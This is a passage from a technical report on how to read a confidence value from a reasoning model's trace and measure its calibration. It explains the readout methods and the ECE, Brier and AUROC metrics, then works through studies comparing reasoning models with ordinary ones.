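# Reading one confidence number from a long reasoning trace and measuring its calibration

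## What is measured: confidence, calibration and reasoning traces

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers, and this working is called its reasoning trace. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of them.

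Two models can both be right 90% of the time while only one of them gives low confidence to its mistakes, and that one is far more useful, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. The evidence therefore comes mostly from research papers, which use quite different methods to read a model's confidence.

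### One number for thousands of tokens

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, analysed the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025. A trace begins with a restatement of the problem, followed by a long first attempt that reaches an interim answer. Any number of further cycles then recheck that attempt or try another route, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before the trace ends with a final decision. In one example, the model counts the ways to seat eight people around a round table if three of them want to sit together. The first attempt gives the correct answer, 720, but a second approach gives 240. The thirteenth cycle gives 240 again, and the twentieth gives 480.

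A model's confidence can change during a reasoning trace even while its answer stays the same. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut off one trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at every token position by inserting the end-of-thinking marker followed by "Answer:", and recorded the answer and confidence each time. The model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every position, but its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out. This is a single trace chosen as an illustration, but it shows why "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless we specify where in the trace we read it.

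Someone still has to choose one confidence value per answer, because a user decides once whether to rely on the answer, and the standard metrics take one confidence value and one right-or-wrong label for each answer.

The ideal confidence value depends on when it is read. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish confidence before thinking from confidence afterwards. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the trace, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ its correctness (1 or 0). Before thinking, the confidence should estimate $P(c=1\mid x)$, the chance that the model will solve the problem. Afterwards, it should estimate $P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat{y})$, the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the right confidence beforehand is 50%. After one attempt, it could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on how that attempt went, and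 both numbers can be perfectly calibrated.

### Four kinds of readout

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's output or internals into one confidence number.

Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the simplest measure. The prompt asks for a probability or a verbal rating, and a script extracts it from the text. If the model writes the expression $w$, the confidence is $p = g(w)$, where $g$ turns "85%" into 0.85 and uses a table to convert a phrase such as "likely" into a number. Researchers have to choose the values in the table. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) took one version from a social-media survey of 123 people. Stated confidence needs only the output text, so it works on any commercial model.

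Answer-token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, given the text before them:

$$p(y\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

A longer answer multiplies more factors and so tends to get a lower product, which is why some researchers take the $T$-th root. The probability also depends on the scoring context, which is the text before the answer. Removing the trace $z$ from that context changes the probability of the same answer. With $z$ included, the probability is often close to 1, because the answer is already worked out in the trace. This readout needs token probabilities, which come from open weights or from a provider that returns them.

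Agreement, usually called self-consistency, needs repeated samples. The model answers the same question $M$ times with independent traces, and the confidence is the share that end in the most common answer:

$$a=\frac{1}{M}\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$$

Agreement can be computed from text alone, but it requires $M$ full traces and a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. With ten samples, the score moves in steps of 0.1. Agreement and answer-token probability both measure how much probability the model puts on an answer, but answer-token probability takes one trace as given, while agreement estimates an average over all the traces the model might have written, $p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$. A model could put 99% on 720 after one trace and 99% on 240 after the next, and only agreement would show the conflict.

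The remaining readouts score the trace itself. At each position $i$ the model has a distribution $P_i$ over possible next tokens, and its entropy $H_i=-\sum_j P_i(j)\log P_i(j)$ is low when one token dominates. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, work with a related quantity, the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

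A peaked distribution gets a high score because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other $k-1$ have tiny probabilities and very negative logarithms, which the minus sign makes positive. The mean of $C_i$ over the whole trace gives one number, but a long fluent stretch can hide a short breakdown. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over sliding windows of a thousand tokens or more and keep the lowest windows, or average over only the last 2,048 tokens. On 30 competition problems with 4,096 traces each, the lowest tenth of windows and the final stretch both separated right traces from wrong ones better than the overall mean did. Computing these scores requires token probabilities, but the scores are not probabilities of being right. $C_i$ has no upper limit, so a score of 12 corresponds to no particular accuracy until someone fits a map from scores to accuracy.

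More elaborate methods use how uncertainty changes along the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) computed several uncertainty measures at every token. It summarized each by its early, middle and late means, its slope and how closely it followed a straight line, then trained a classifier on the 30 resulting features. Some features require gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. The tests covered five small models on grade-school maths problems. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.807, meaning that a random right answer outscored a random wrong one about 81% of the time. Self-certainty, a plain average over the trace, ranged from 0.491 to 0.728. The improvement over self-certainty varied by model. For Qwen 3, one of the two reasoning models tested, a simpler classifier scored 0.727 and self-certainty scored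 0.728.

The crudest trace score is length. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, but *U-Space* (2026) reports that the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, so length is informative about a set of answers and not sufficient for any single one. Its usefulness is not limited to reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared twelve confidence signals on eight models and found the strongest result for output length, an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, in a model with no reasoning training.

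### Where the first three came from

Stated confidence, answer-token probability and agreement were all used to measure confidence before reasoning models existed. The early results come from models that answered directly or after a few lines of working, so they are not evidence about current systems.

Researchers first used agreement between sampled answers to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 short chains of reasoning per question from Google's PaLM-540B and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noted that the share of agreeing samples correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence.

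Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did the standard study of answer-token probability, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Without listed options, the probability spreads over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of any one phrasing no longer measures the model's confidence in the answer. For free-form answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability of "True". Calibration depended on format throughout, and replacing one multiple-choice option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

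Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans did early work on stated confidence in 2022, when they fine-tuned a model to express its uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues showed that prompting was enough for chat models trained with human feedback. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for what they call the model's conditional probability. Many of the commercial models did not return token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability from ten sampled answers, which makes it a measure of agreement in this report's terms. The experiment therefore compared stated confidence with agreement, though the result is often retold as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

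In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers in one framework. The stated values fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school maths, confidence stated after a short chain of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.548, barely above chance, while agreement across five samples had an AUROC of 0.927.

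### Calibration and discrimination

That last comparison concerns discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can discriminate without being calibrated, or be calibrated without discriminating. Calibration depends on the confidence values and not just their order, and a confidence $p_i$ is calibrated if $\Pr(c=1\mid p_i=p)=p$ for every $p$.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

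$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-c_i)^2$$

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

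$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Take ten invented answers, six of them right, from a model that states three different confidences. Each confidence falls in its own bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.065 |

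The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.28. All three bins are overconfident, so the ECE equals mean confidence (0.88) minus accuracy (0.60). When some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident, the ECE depends on the choice of bins.

The ten squared differences sum to 2.825, so the Brier score is 0.2825. The one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 contributes 0.9025 of that sum, nearly a third.

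AUROC compares each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 point if the right answer has the higher confidence and half a point if the two tie. The wrong answer at 0.95 ties with four right answers and ranks above the other two, for 2 points. The two wrong answers at 0.85 each rank below four right answers and tie with two, for 5 points each. The wrong answer at 0.65 ranks below all six, for 6 points. The total is 18 points, so the AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75.

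If we replace every one of the model's confidences with 0.60, its overall accuracy, all the answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is exactly zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the 0.2825 from the model's own confidences. The constant does better on two of the three metrics even though, unlike the model's confidences, it carries no information about individual answers.

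Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 93.6% of the grade-school maths problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but the confidences were all identical and so could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score's behaviour is less mysterious once split up. When all answers in a bin share one confidence $p_m$, with $w_m$ the bin's share of answers, $a_m$ its accuracy and $\bar{a}$ the overall accuracy,

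$$\text{BS}=\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})-\sum_m w_m(a_m-\bar{a})^2+\sum_m w_m(p_m-a_m)^2$$

For the ten answers this is 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.1025. The first term depends only on accuracy, the second is credit for sorting answers into better and worse groups, and the third is the penalty for miscalibration. For the constant, the second and third terms are both zero. A Brier score can improve just because a model gets more questions right, since the first term is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. This complicates comparisons between a reasoning model and a less accurate ordinary one.

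### Recalibration

Recalibration uses held-out answers to fit a map from raw scores to probabilities, then applies the map to new answers. In the example, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.80, 0.85 would become 0.50, and 0.65 would become 0.

| Confidence used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.28 | 0.2825 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| After recalibration | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

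The zero in the last row is guaranteed because the map was fitted to the same answers it is scored on. A fair test would use new answers. A strictly increasing map keeps every pair of scores in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC. A large ECE may therefore be easy to fix, but this kind of map cannot improve poor discrimination.

A common recalibration method is temperature scaling, which raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, $\tilde{p}_i\propto p_i^{1/T}$. A temperature $T$ above 1 moves extreme values towards the middle. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that the same temperature, $T=2.5$, largely corrected this on three evaluations. Other recalibration methods can change the ranking. Tian and colleagues also tried assigning each verbal rating its measured accuracy on held-out questions, which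 can put "likely" above "highly likely" if answers rated "likely" were correct more often on those questions.

### What a calibration claim depends on

A sentence such as "this model is overconfident" rests on at least five choices:

- Which answer. It may be the answer from one trace or the most common answer across many. Some traces also reach no answer within the token limit. Grünefeld and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples from their two reasoning models for this reason, so their figures describe the traces that finished.
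- Which readout. Beyond the choice among the four kinds, each has settings of its own, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of samples or the length of the window.
- When it is read. The options are before thinking, after the answer, or partway through a trace that the experimenter has cut short.
- How answers are graded. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether an answer matched the reference, because exact matching marks too many correct answers wrong. Althoubi used exact matching on purpose, since a grader that is biased by length will flatter any confidence score that tracks length. Parsing matters as well: until Althoubi removed replies that fitted none of the options, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test.
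- Which metric. Even the name ECE does not settle it. Pavlovic defines it with bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps.

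## Confidence stated after thinking: six reasoning models against their ordinary counterparts

Before reasoning models existed, language models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with most values near the top of the scale. A study by Yoon and colleagues is the main evidence that a long reasoning trace improves calibration.

### The comparison

The study covers six open-weight reasoning models from early 2025, each with about 32 billion parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ all derive from Qwen2.5-32B, so their ordinary counterpart is Qwen2.5-Instruct. GLM-Z1 pairs with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. Qwen3 serves as its own counterpart because users can switch off its thinking mode.

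Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and those in NonambigQA have one clear reading. The other four are the maths and non-maths portions of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues included the two factual datasets because long thinking barely changes accuracy on them, so an improvement in calibration should come from the confidence values rather than from more correct answers.

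All models received the same prompt, with instructions to reason step by step to an answer, assess their confidence in it, and then choose one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Each class counts as its midpoint, so "Almost certain" counts as 95% confidence. Because the ordinary models also reasoned before answering, the experiment compares long, self-correcting traces with short, mostly linear ones.

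R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their confidence as instructed. When one of these models finished thinking, Yoon and colleagues removed the end-of-thinking marker and inserted the opening of a new passage ("Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process") for the model to continue. This gave the three models a second round of generation that the ordinary models lacked. As a check, they also prompted the ordinary models in two turns, one for the answer and one for the confidence, but this did not close the calibration gap with the reasoning models. On TriviaQA, ECE barely changed for three of the four ordinary models, and for GLM-4 it rose from 0.084 to 0.150.

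### Better calibration, with some exceptions

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was strictly better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, meaning better on every metric. These are the results on the factual datasets for three of the pairs, with the ordinary model first in each:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
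| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.120 | 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.175 | 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
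| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-Deep | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.743 |

GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than GLM-4 on NonambigQA despite being seven points less accurate, so higher accuracy cannot explain its better calibration. The improvement varied a lot between models. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill's expected calibration error (ECE) was two thirds lower than its ordinary counterpart's, while EXAONE-Deep's was a fifth lower.

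The improvement came with a wider spread of confidence values. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave 85% or 95% confidence on more than four fifths of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill used more of the scale, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy. But it rarely gave a confidence below 55%, which makes it overconfident on any dataset where it is right less than half the time.

On NonambigQA the reasoning models did better than their counterparts, but still not well. A model that always stated a confidence equal to its overall accuracy $\bar{a}$ would have a Brier score of $\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$. R1-Distill scored 0.241, slightly better than its constant-confidence baseline of 0.250. GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep scored worse than their baselines of 0.245 and 0.248.

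The count of 33 also needs careful interpretation. In all three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues name, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on a multiple-choice dataset. They attribute this to the format, because an ordinary model tends to state 95% when the answer it worked out is among the options, and 85% when it isn't and the model has to choose the closest one. A missing option is a real sign of error, but open-ended questions don't provide it.

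The full results contain a fourth exception: on MMLU-Pro maths, R1-Distill had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094), which brings the count to 32 of 36. The preprint also gives QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode the same figures, to three decimals, on all six datasets. Two different models would not produce identical results, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 20 of 24. Unfortunately, leaving out Qwen3 removes the cleanest comparison in the study, which switches thinking on and off in the same model.

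Differences in accuracy confound the results on the reasoning datasets. On MMLU-Pro maths, R1-Distill had a better Brier score than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.121 against 0.170), but it also answered more questions correctly (78.5% against 66.9%). Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.169 for R1-Distill and 0.221 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both models improved on that baseline by about 0.05, Qwen2.5-Instruct by slightly more, so R1-Distill's better Brier score on this dataset reflects its higher accuracy rather than confidence that tracks its mistakes more closely.

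### Discrimination improved less reliably

Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison between R1-Distill and Qwen2.5-Instruct on five resampled sets of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The reasoning model was clearly better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.051 (standard deviation 0.014) against 0.100 (standard deviation 0.017) for the ordinary model. Their mean AUROCs were 0.789 and 0.774, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so that difference could easily be noise.

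The main experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, but developers usually recommend random sampling for reasoning models. When Yoon and colleagues sampled from R1-Distill at its recommended temperature, its ECE was still better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's (0.070 against 0.129 on TriviaQA), but its AUROC fell slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct's on both factual datasets. For this pair, then, there is much stronger evidence that thinking improved calibration than that it improved discrimination. By contrast, GLM-Z1's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.10 higher than GLM-4's.

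More elaborate prompts narrowed the gap for some ordinary models. One such prompt has the model reason in four steps and state its confidence after each. With this prompt, EXAONE-3.5 reached an ECE of 0.269 on NonambigQA, better than EXAONE-Deep's 0.288. No prompt brought Qwen2.5-Instruct close to R1-Distill's ECE on either factual dataset.

### Cutting traces short

If the trace itself improves the confidence, a longer portion of it should give better calibration than a shorter one. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting every trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens. At each cut they read the answer and confidence as in the Cleisthenes example. They used the factual datasets, where an early cut changes the answers less than it would in maths.

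The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the trace became available. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning. For R1-Distill on TriviaQA, going from no trace to the full trace raised accuracy only from 0.697 to 0.727, but it reduced ECE from 0.150 to 0.042 and raised AUROC from 0.689 to 0.782.

Yoon and colleagues fitted straight lines to the eleven cuts and found statistically significant improvement in most cases. These tests probably overstate the evidence, because all eleven cuts use the same questions and each portion of the trace contains the previous one. The agreement in direction across several model families is more persuasive. The trend is an average over many questions, so confidence can still rise and fall within a single trace.

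### Editing the trace

To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's traces and had the model state its confidence again from the edited text. In one version, they dropped the inserted passage in which the model assesses its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed every detour and kept only the text that directly supports the final answer.

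One question is which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the original trace, the model leans towards Denmark, expresses uncertainty, and considers the United Kingdom, Canada, Sweden and Norway. The version without hedges still covers the other countries but identifies the order as Danish without qualification. The version without detours is a few sentences long and mentions only Denmark.

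| Trace given to R1-Distill | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA Brier | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence passage | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| Without detours | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
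| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

Dropping the confidence passage made little difference. Most of the useful information about the model's confidence was already in its work on the question.

Removing hedges made calibration worse but improved discrimination. Yoon and colleagues found that without hedges, the model's stated confidence was either 95% or 65% for nearly every TriviaQA answer. The answers at 95% were generally right, and those at 65% were generally wrong.

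A rough reconstruction shows how this produces both results. Suppose the model used only those two values, giving 95% to 62% of its answers and 65% to the other 38%, and was right on 94% of the first group and 38% of the second. The ECE is then 0.109, as published, and the other figures are close: accuracy is 0.727 (published: 0.726), AUROC 0.833 (0.837) and the Brier score 0.152 (0.154). Nearly all of the calibration error comes from the second group, where stated confidence is 27 points higher than accuracy. AUROC is still high because it depends only on how well the confidence values sort right answers from wrong ones, and the two groups differ greatly in accuracy. Recalibration could remove most of the ECE by mapping 65% to 38%.

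Using only two confidence values does not generally raise AUROC, though Yoon and colleagues suggest that it does. AUROC counts a tie between a correct and an incorrect answer as half, which is what random ordering would score on average. Merging several confidence values into one therefore raises AUROC only if the model's ordering within the merged group was worse than random. So either the model sorted its answers better after the edit, or its finer distinctions before the edit were misleading.

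GPT-4.1 may have contributed to the better sorting. It turned hedged statements into plain ones, and it knows many of the answers. If it wrote more assertively when the trace was right, some of its knowledge would have leaked into the edited text. The experimenters checked 100 edits by hand and judged that 91 both removed the hedges and kept the rest of the content, but this check might have missed small differences in tone.

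Removing the detours made all three metrics worse. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly worse than with no trace. This edit also removes most hedges, so losing either the detours or the hedges could explain the change in ECE. The AUROC is more informative. Both rewritten versions lack hedges, but only one keeps the alternatives the model considered, and its AUROC is 0.837, against 0.734 for the other. The alternatives seem to let the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the hedges mainly seem to lower its confidence to a more realistic level.

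### More thinking, or a different kind

Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make the models continue, but calibration on NonambigQA did not reliably improve. Other studies have found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they think longer. Detours could still help calibration, because extending a trace past its natural end is a different intervention from cutting it short. A trace that the model ended by itself may already contain the alternatives worth considering.

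Yoon and colleagues also had three ordinary models reason in the style of R1-Distill by putting three of its traces into the prompt as examples. All three models improved on every calibration metric on both factual datasets, compared with the two-turn prompt. GLM-4 improved most. Its NonambigQA ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, which is better than the 0.209 of GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from the same family. The result supports the view that calibration depends on what is in the trace rather than on the training of reasoning models. It also means that measured differences between reasoning and ordinary models are partly due to how the models were prompted.

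### What the number estimates at each moment

A confidence read before thinking and one read afterwards estimate different things, as Finlay and colleagues argue in their work on CALIBER, so they also need different targets. Suppose a model makes $N$ attempts at a question and $c_j$ is 1 if attempt $j$ is right. The confidence before thinking should match the share of attempts that succeed,

$$\hat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j$$

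and the confidence after attempt $i$ should match $c_i$, the correctness of that attempt. The first target depends on the model as well as the question. It is the model's own success rate, and a stronger model would have a higher one.

The two quantities are linked. Averaged over all the traces the model might write, the ideal confidence after thinking equals the ideal confidence before it:

$$P(c=1\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\hat{y}\mid x}\big[P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat{y})\big]$$

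Consider again the model that solves a problem in half of its attempts. Suppose that half of its traces go smoothly and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half go badly and lead to it 10% of the time. A confidence of 50% before thinking has an expected Brier score of 0.25. After thinking, the right confidence is 90% or 10%, depending on the trace, and the expected score falls to 0.09. Both forecasts are calibrated, and the second is better only because the trace supplied more information.

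In the experiment with shortened traces, we would expect any forecaster's Brier score and AUROC to improve somewhat as it gets more information. The improvement in ECE needs a different explanation, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of zero wherever the trace was cut.

At 0%, with the trace removed, the model gives an immediate answer $\hat{y}_0$ and then rates it, so the reading estimates $P(c=1\mid x,\hat{y}_0)$. Confidence before thinking, as Finlay and colleagues define it, instead concerns the answer the model will reach after it has thought. The distinction hardly matters on TriviaQA, because R1-Distill is almost as accurate without a trace. It could matter more on a hard maths problem, where a model might have a 10% chance of guessing the answer immediately and a 90% chance of working it out.

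Finlay and colleagues trained their models to give one confidence number before the trace and another after the answer, so their results show that a model can learn to give both. They don't show that an off-the-shelf model distinguishes between the two when asked "how confident are you?"

One test is to sample several traces for one question, average the confidences stated after them, and compare that average with the share of correct answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean squared gap between the two, called the capability Brier score. Qwen3-8B, a smaller reasoning model, scored 0.106 on maths benchmarks and 0.275 on general ones, after training that rewarded it for good Brier scores. A score of 0.275 corresponds to a typical gap of about 50 percentage points. Part of this is sampling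 noise, since most questions had only four traces, but such noise can add at most about 0.06 to the score.

### Recovering the confidence from the trace

Yoon and colleagues' edits suggest that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the text in its context. Podolak and Verma test this more directly in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), using DeepSeek R1-32B and 270 questions. When the model gave an answer and then a confidence without a long trace, it was regularly overconfident, although semantic entropy was a reliable signal for the same model.

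Semantic entropy is a relative of agreement. The experimenter samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If $q_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$,

$$S=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, and it grows as the samples spread over more groups. It depends on all the groups, whereas agreement depends only on the largest.

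Podolak and Verma suspected that semantic entropy worked better because it used more computation. Sampling many answers reveals alternatives the model could plausibly give, which a single quick answer does not. A long trace could do the same within one response, so they made the model write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its stated confidence became much more informative, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

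Podolak and Verma then gave the trace alone to a second model and had it estimate the confidence. Its estimates were very similar to R1's own and separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The two AUROCs were 0.841 and 0.851, which is not a meaningful difference with 270 questions. They conclude that the stated number might only summarize the alternatives that came up in the trace. If so, the model has no private knowledge of its own reliability to report.

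The experiment makes this view plausible but doesn't establish it. Traces often contain explicit remarks about confidence, which the second model could have repeated. In the Order of the Elephant trace, for instance, R1-Distill writes that it is "fairly confident" before it gives any rating. The second model may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. And if R1 has private information about its own reliability, that information could have appeared in the trace, where any reader would find it.

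A model can state very different confidence on the same question depending on whether it first writes a long reasoning trace. A study that skips the trace to save time, or leaves it out of the context when asking for the confidence, therefore doesn't measure the confidence the model would state after the trace.

### One sampled number or an average

Stated confidence usually comes from a single piece of generated text. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe it as a draw from a distribution $\pi(v\mid x,z,\hat{y})$ over confidence values $v$, given the question, trace and answer. In practice this distribution is narrow. When they sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on maths problems, fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. The values were concentrated near the top of the range for wrong answers as well.

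These results look much worse than those for R1-Distill. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B was right 55% of the time before any calibration training, with an ECE of 0.369, so its mean confidence was around 92%. The models are smaller, however, and they stated a number instead of choosing a labelled class. The answer format alone can make a large difference. When Yoon and colleagues asked R1-Distill for a bare number, its TriviaQA ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.184.

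An experimenter with access to token probabilities can use the whole distribution instead of a single draw. The simplest case is a prompt that asks for a confidence from 0 to 9, since the reply is then one token. After the trace and the answer, the experimenter reads the probability $\pi_d$ of each digit $d$, gives each digit a confidence value $v_d$, such as $d/10$, and takes the weighted average:

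$$\bar{v}=\frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9}v_d\,\pi_d}{\sum_{d=0}^{9}\pi_d}$$

The denominator corrects for any probability on tokens that are not digits.

Suppose the model puts 95% probability on the digit 9 and 5% on 8 for one answer, and 55% on 9 and 45% on 6 for another. Greedy decoding gives 0.9 both times. The weighted averages are 0.895 and 0.765, so using them breaks a tie that would otherwise count as half in the AUROC.

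Averaging also removes the noise from random sampling. For a fixed question, trace and answer, let $c$ be the answer's correctness and let $V$ be a confidence sampled from the distribution. If the probabilities of the digits sum to 1, the expected squared error of the sampled value is

$$\mathbb{E}[(V-c)^2]=(\bar{v}-c)^2+\text{Var}(V)$$

The average has only the first term. In the second example, averaging improves the expected Brier score by exactly the variance, about 0.022. This result doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which has no sampling noise and may happen to land closer to the truth.

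Two-digit percentages need more work because some models write "95" as two tokens. The probability of 95 is then the probability of "9" times the probability of "5" given "9", and the experimenter has to sum over every number the model might write, including 100, which starts with a "1".

This readout uses the probabilities of the tokens in the confidence statement, not those in the answer, so it should not be confused with answer-token probability. It requires access to those probabilities, whereas the main convenience of ordinary stated confidence is that it requires only the text. It can help only to the extent that the distribution is spread out. If a model puts 99% of its probability on the digit 9 whether its answer is right or wrong, the weighted average will always be close to 0.9.

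## Studies in which more thinking raised overconfidence

Yoon and colleagues found that a long reasoning trace improves calibration, but Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models are typically overconfident and that deeper reasoning makes them more so. Their detailed results are more mixed, mainly because deeper reasoning also changes accuracy.

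### Four reasoning models on five benchmarks

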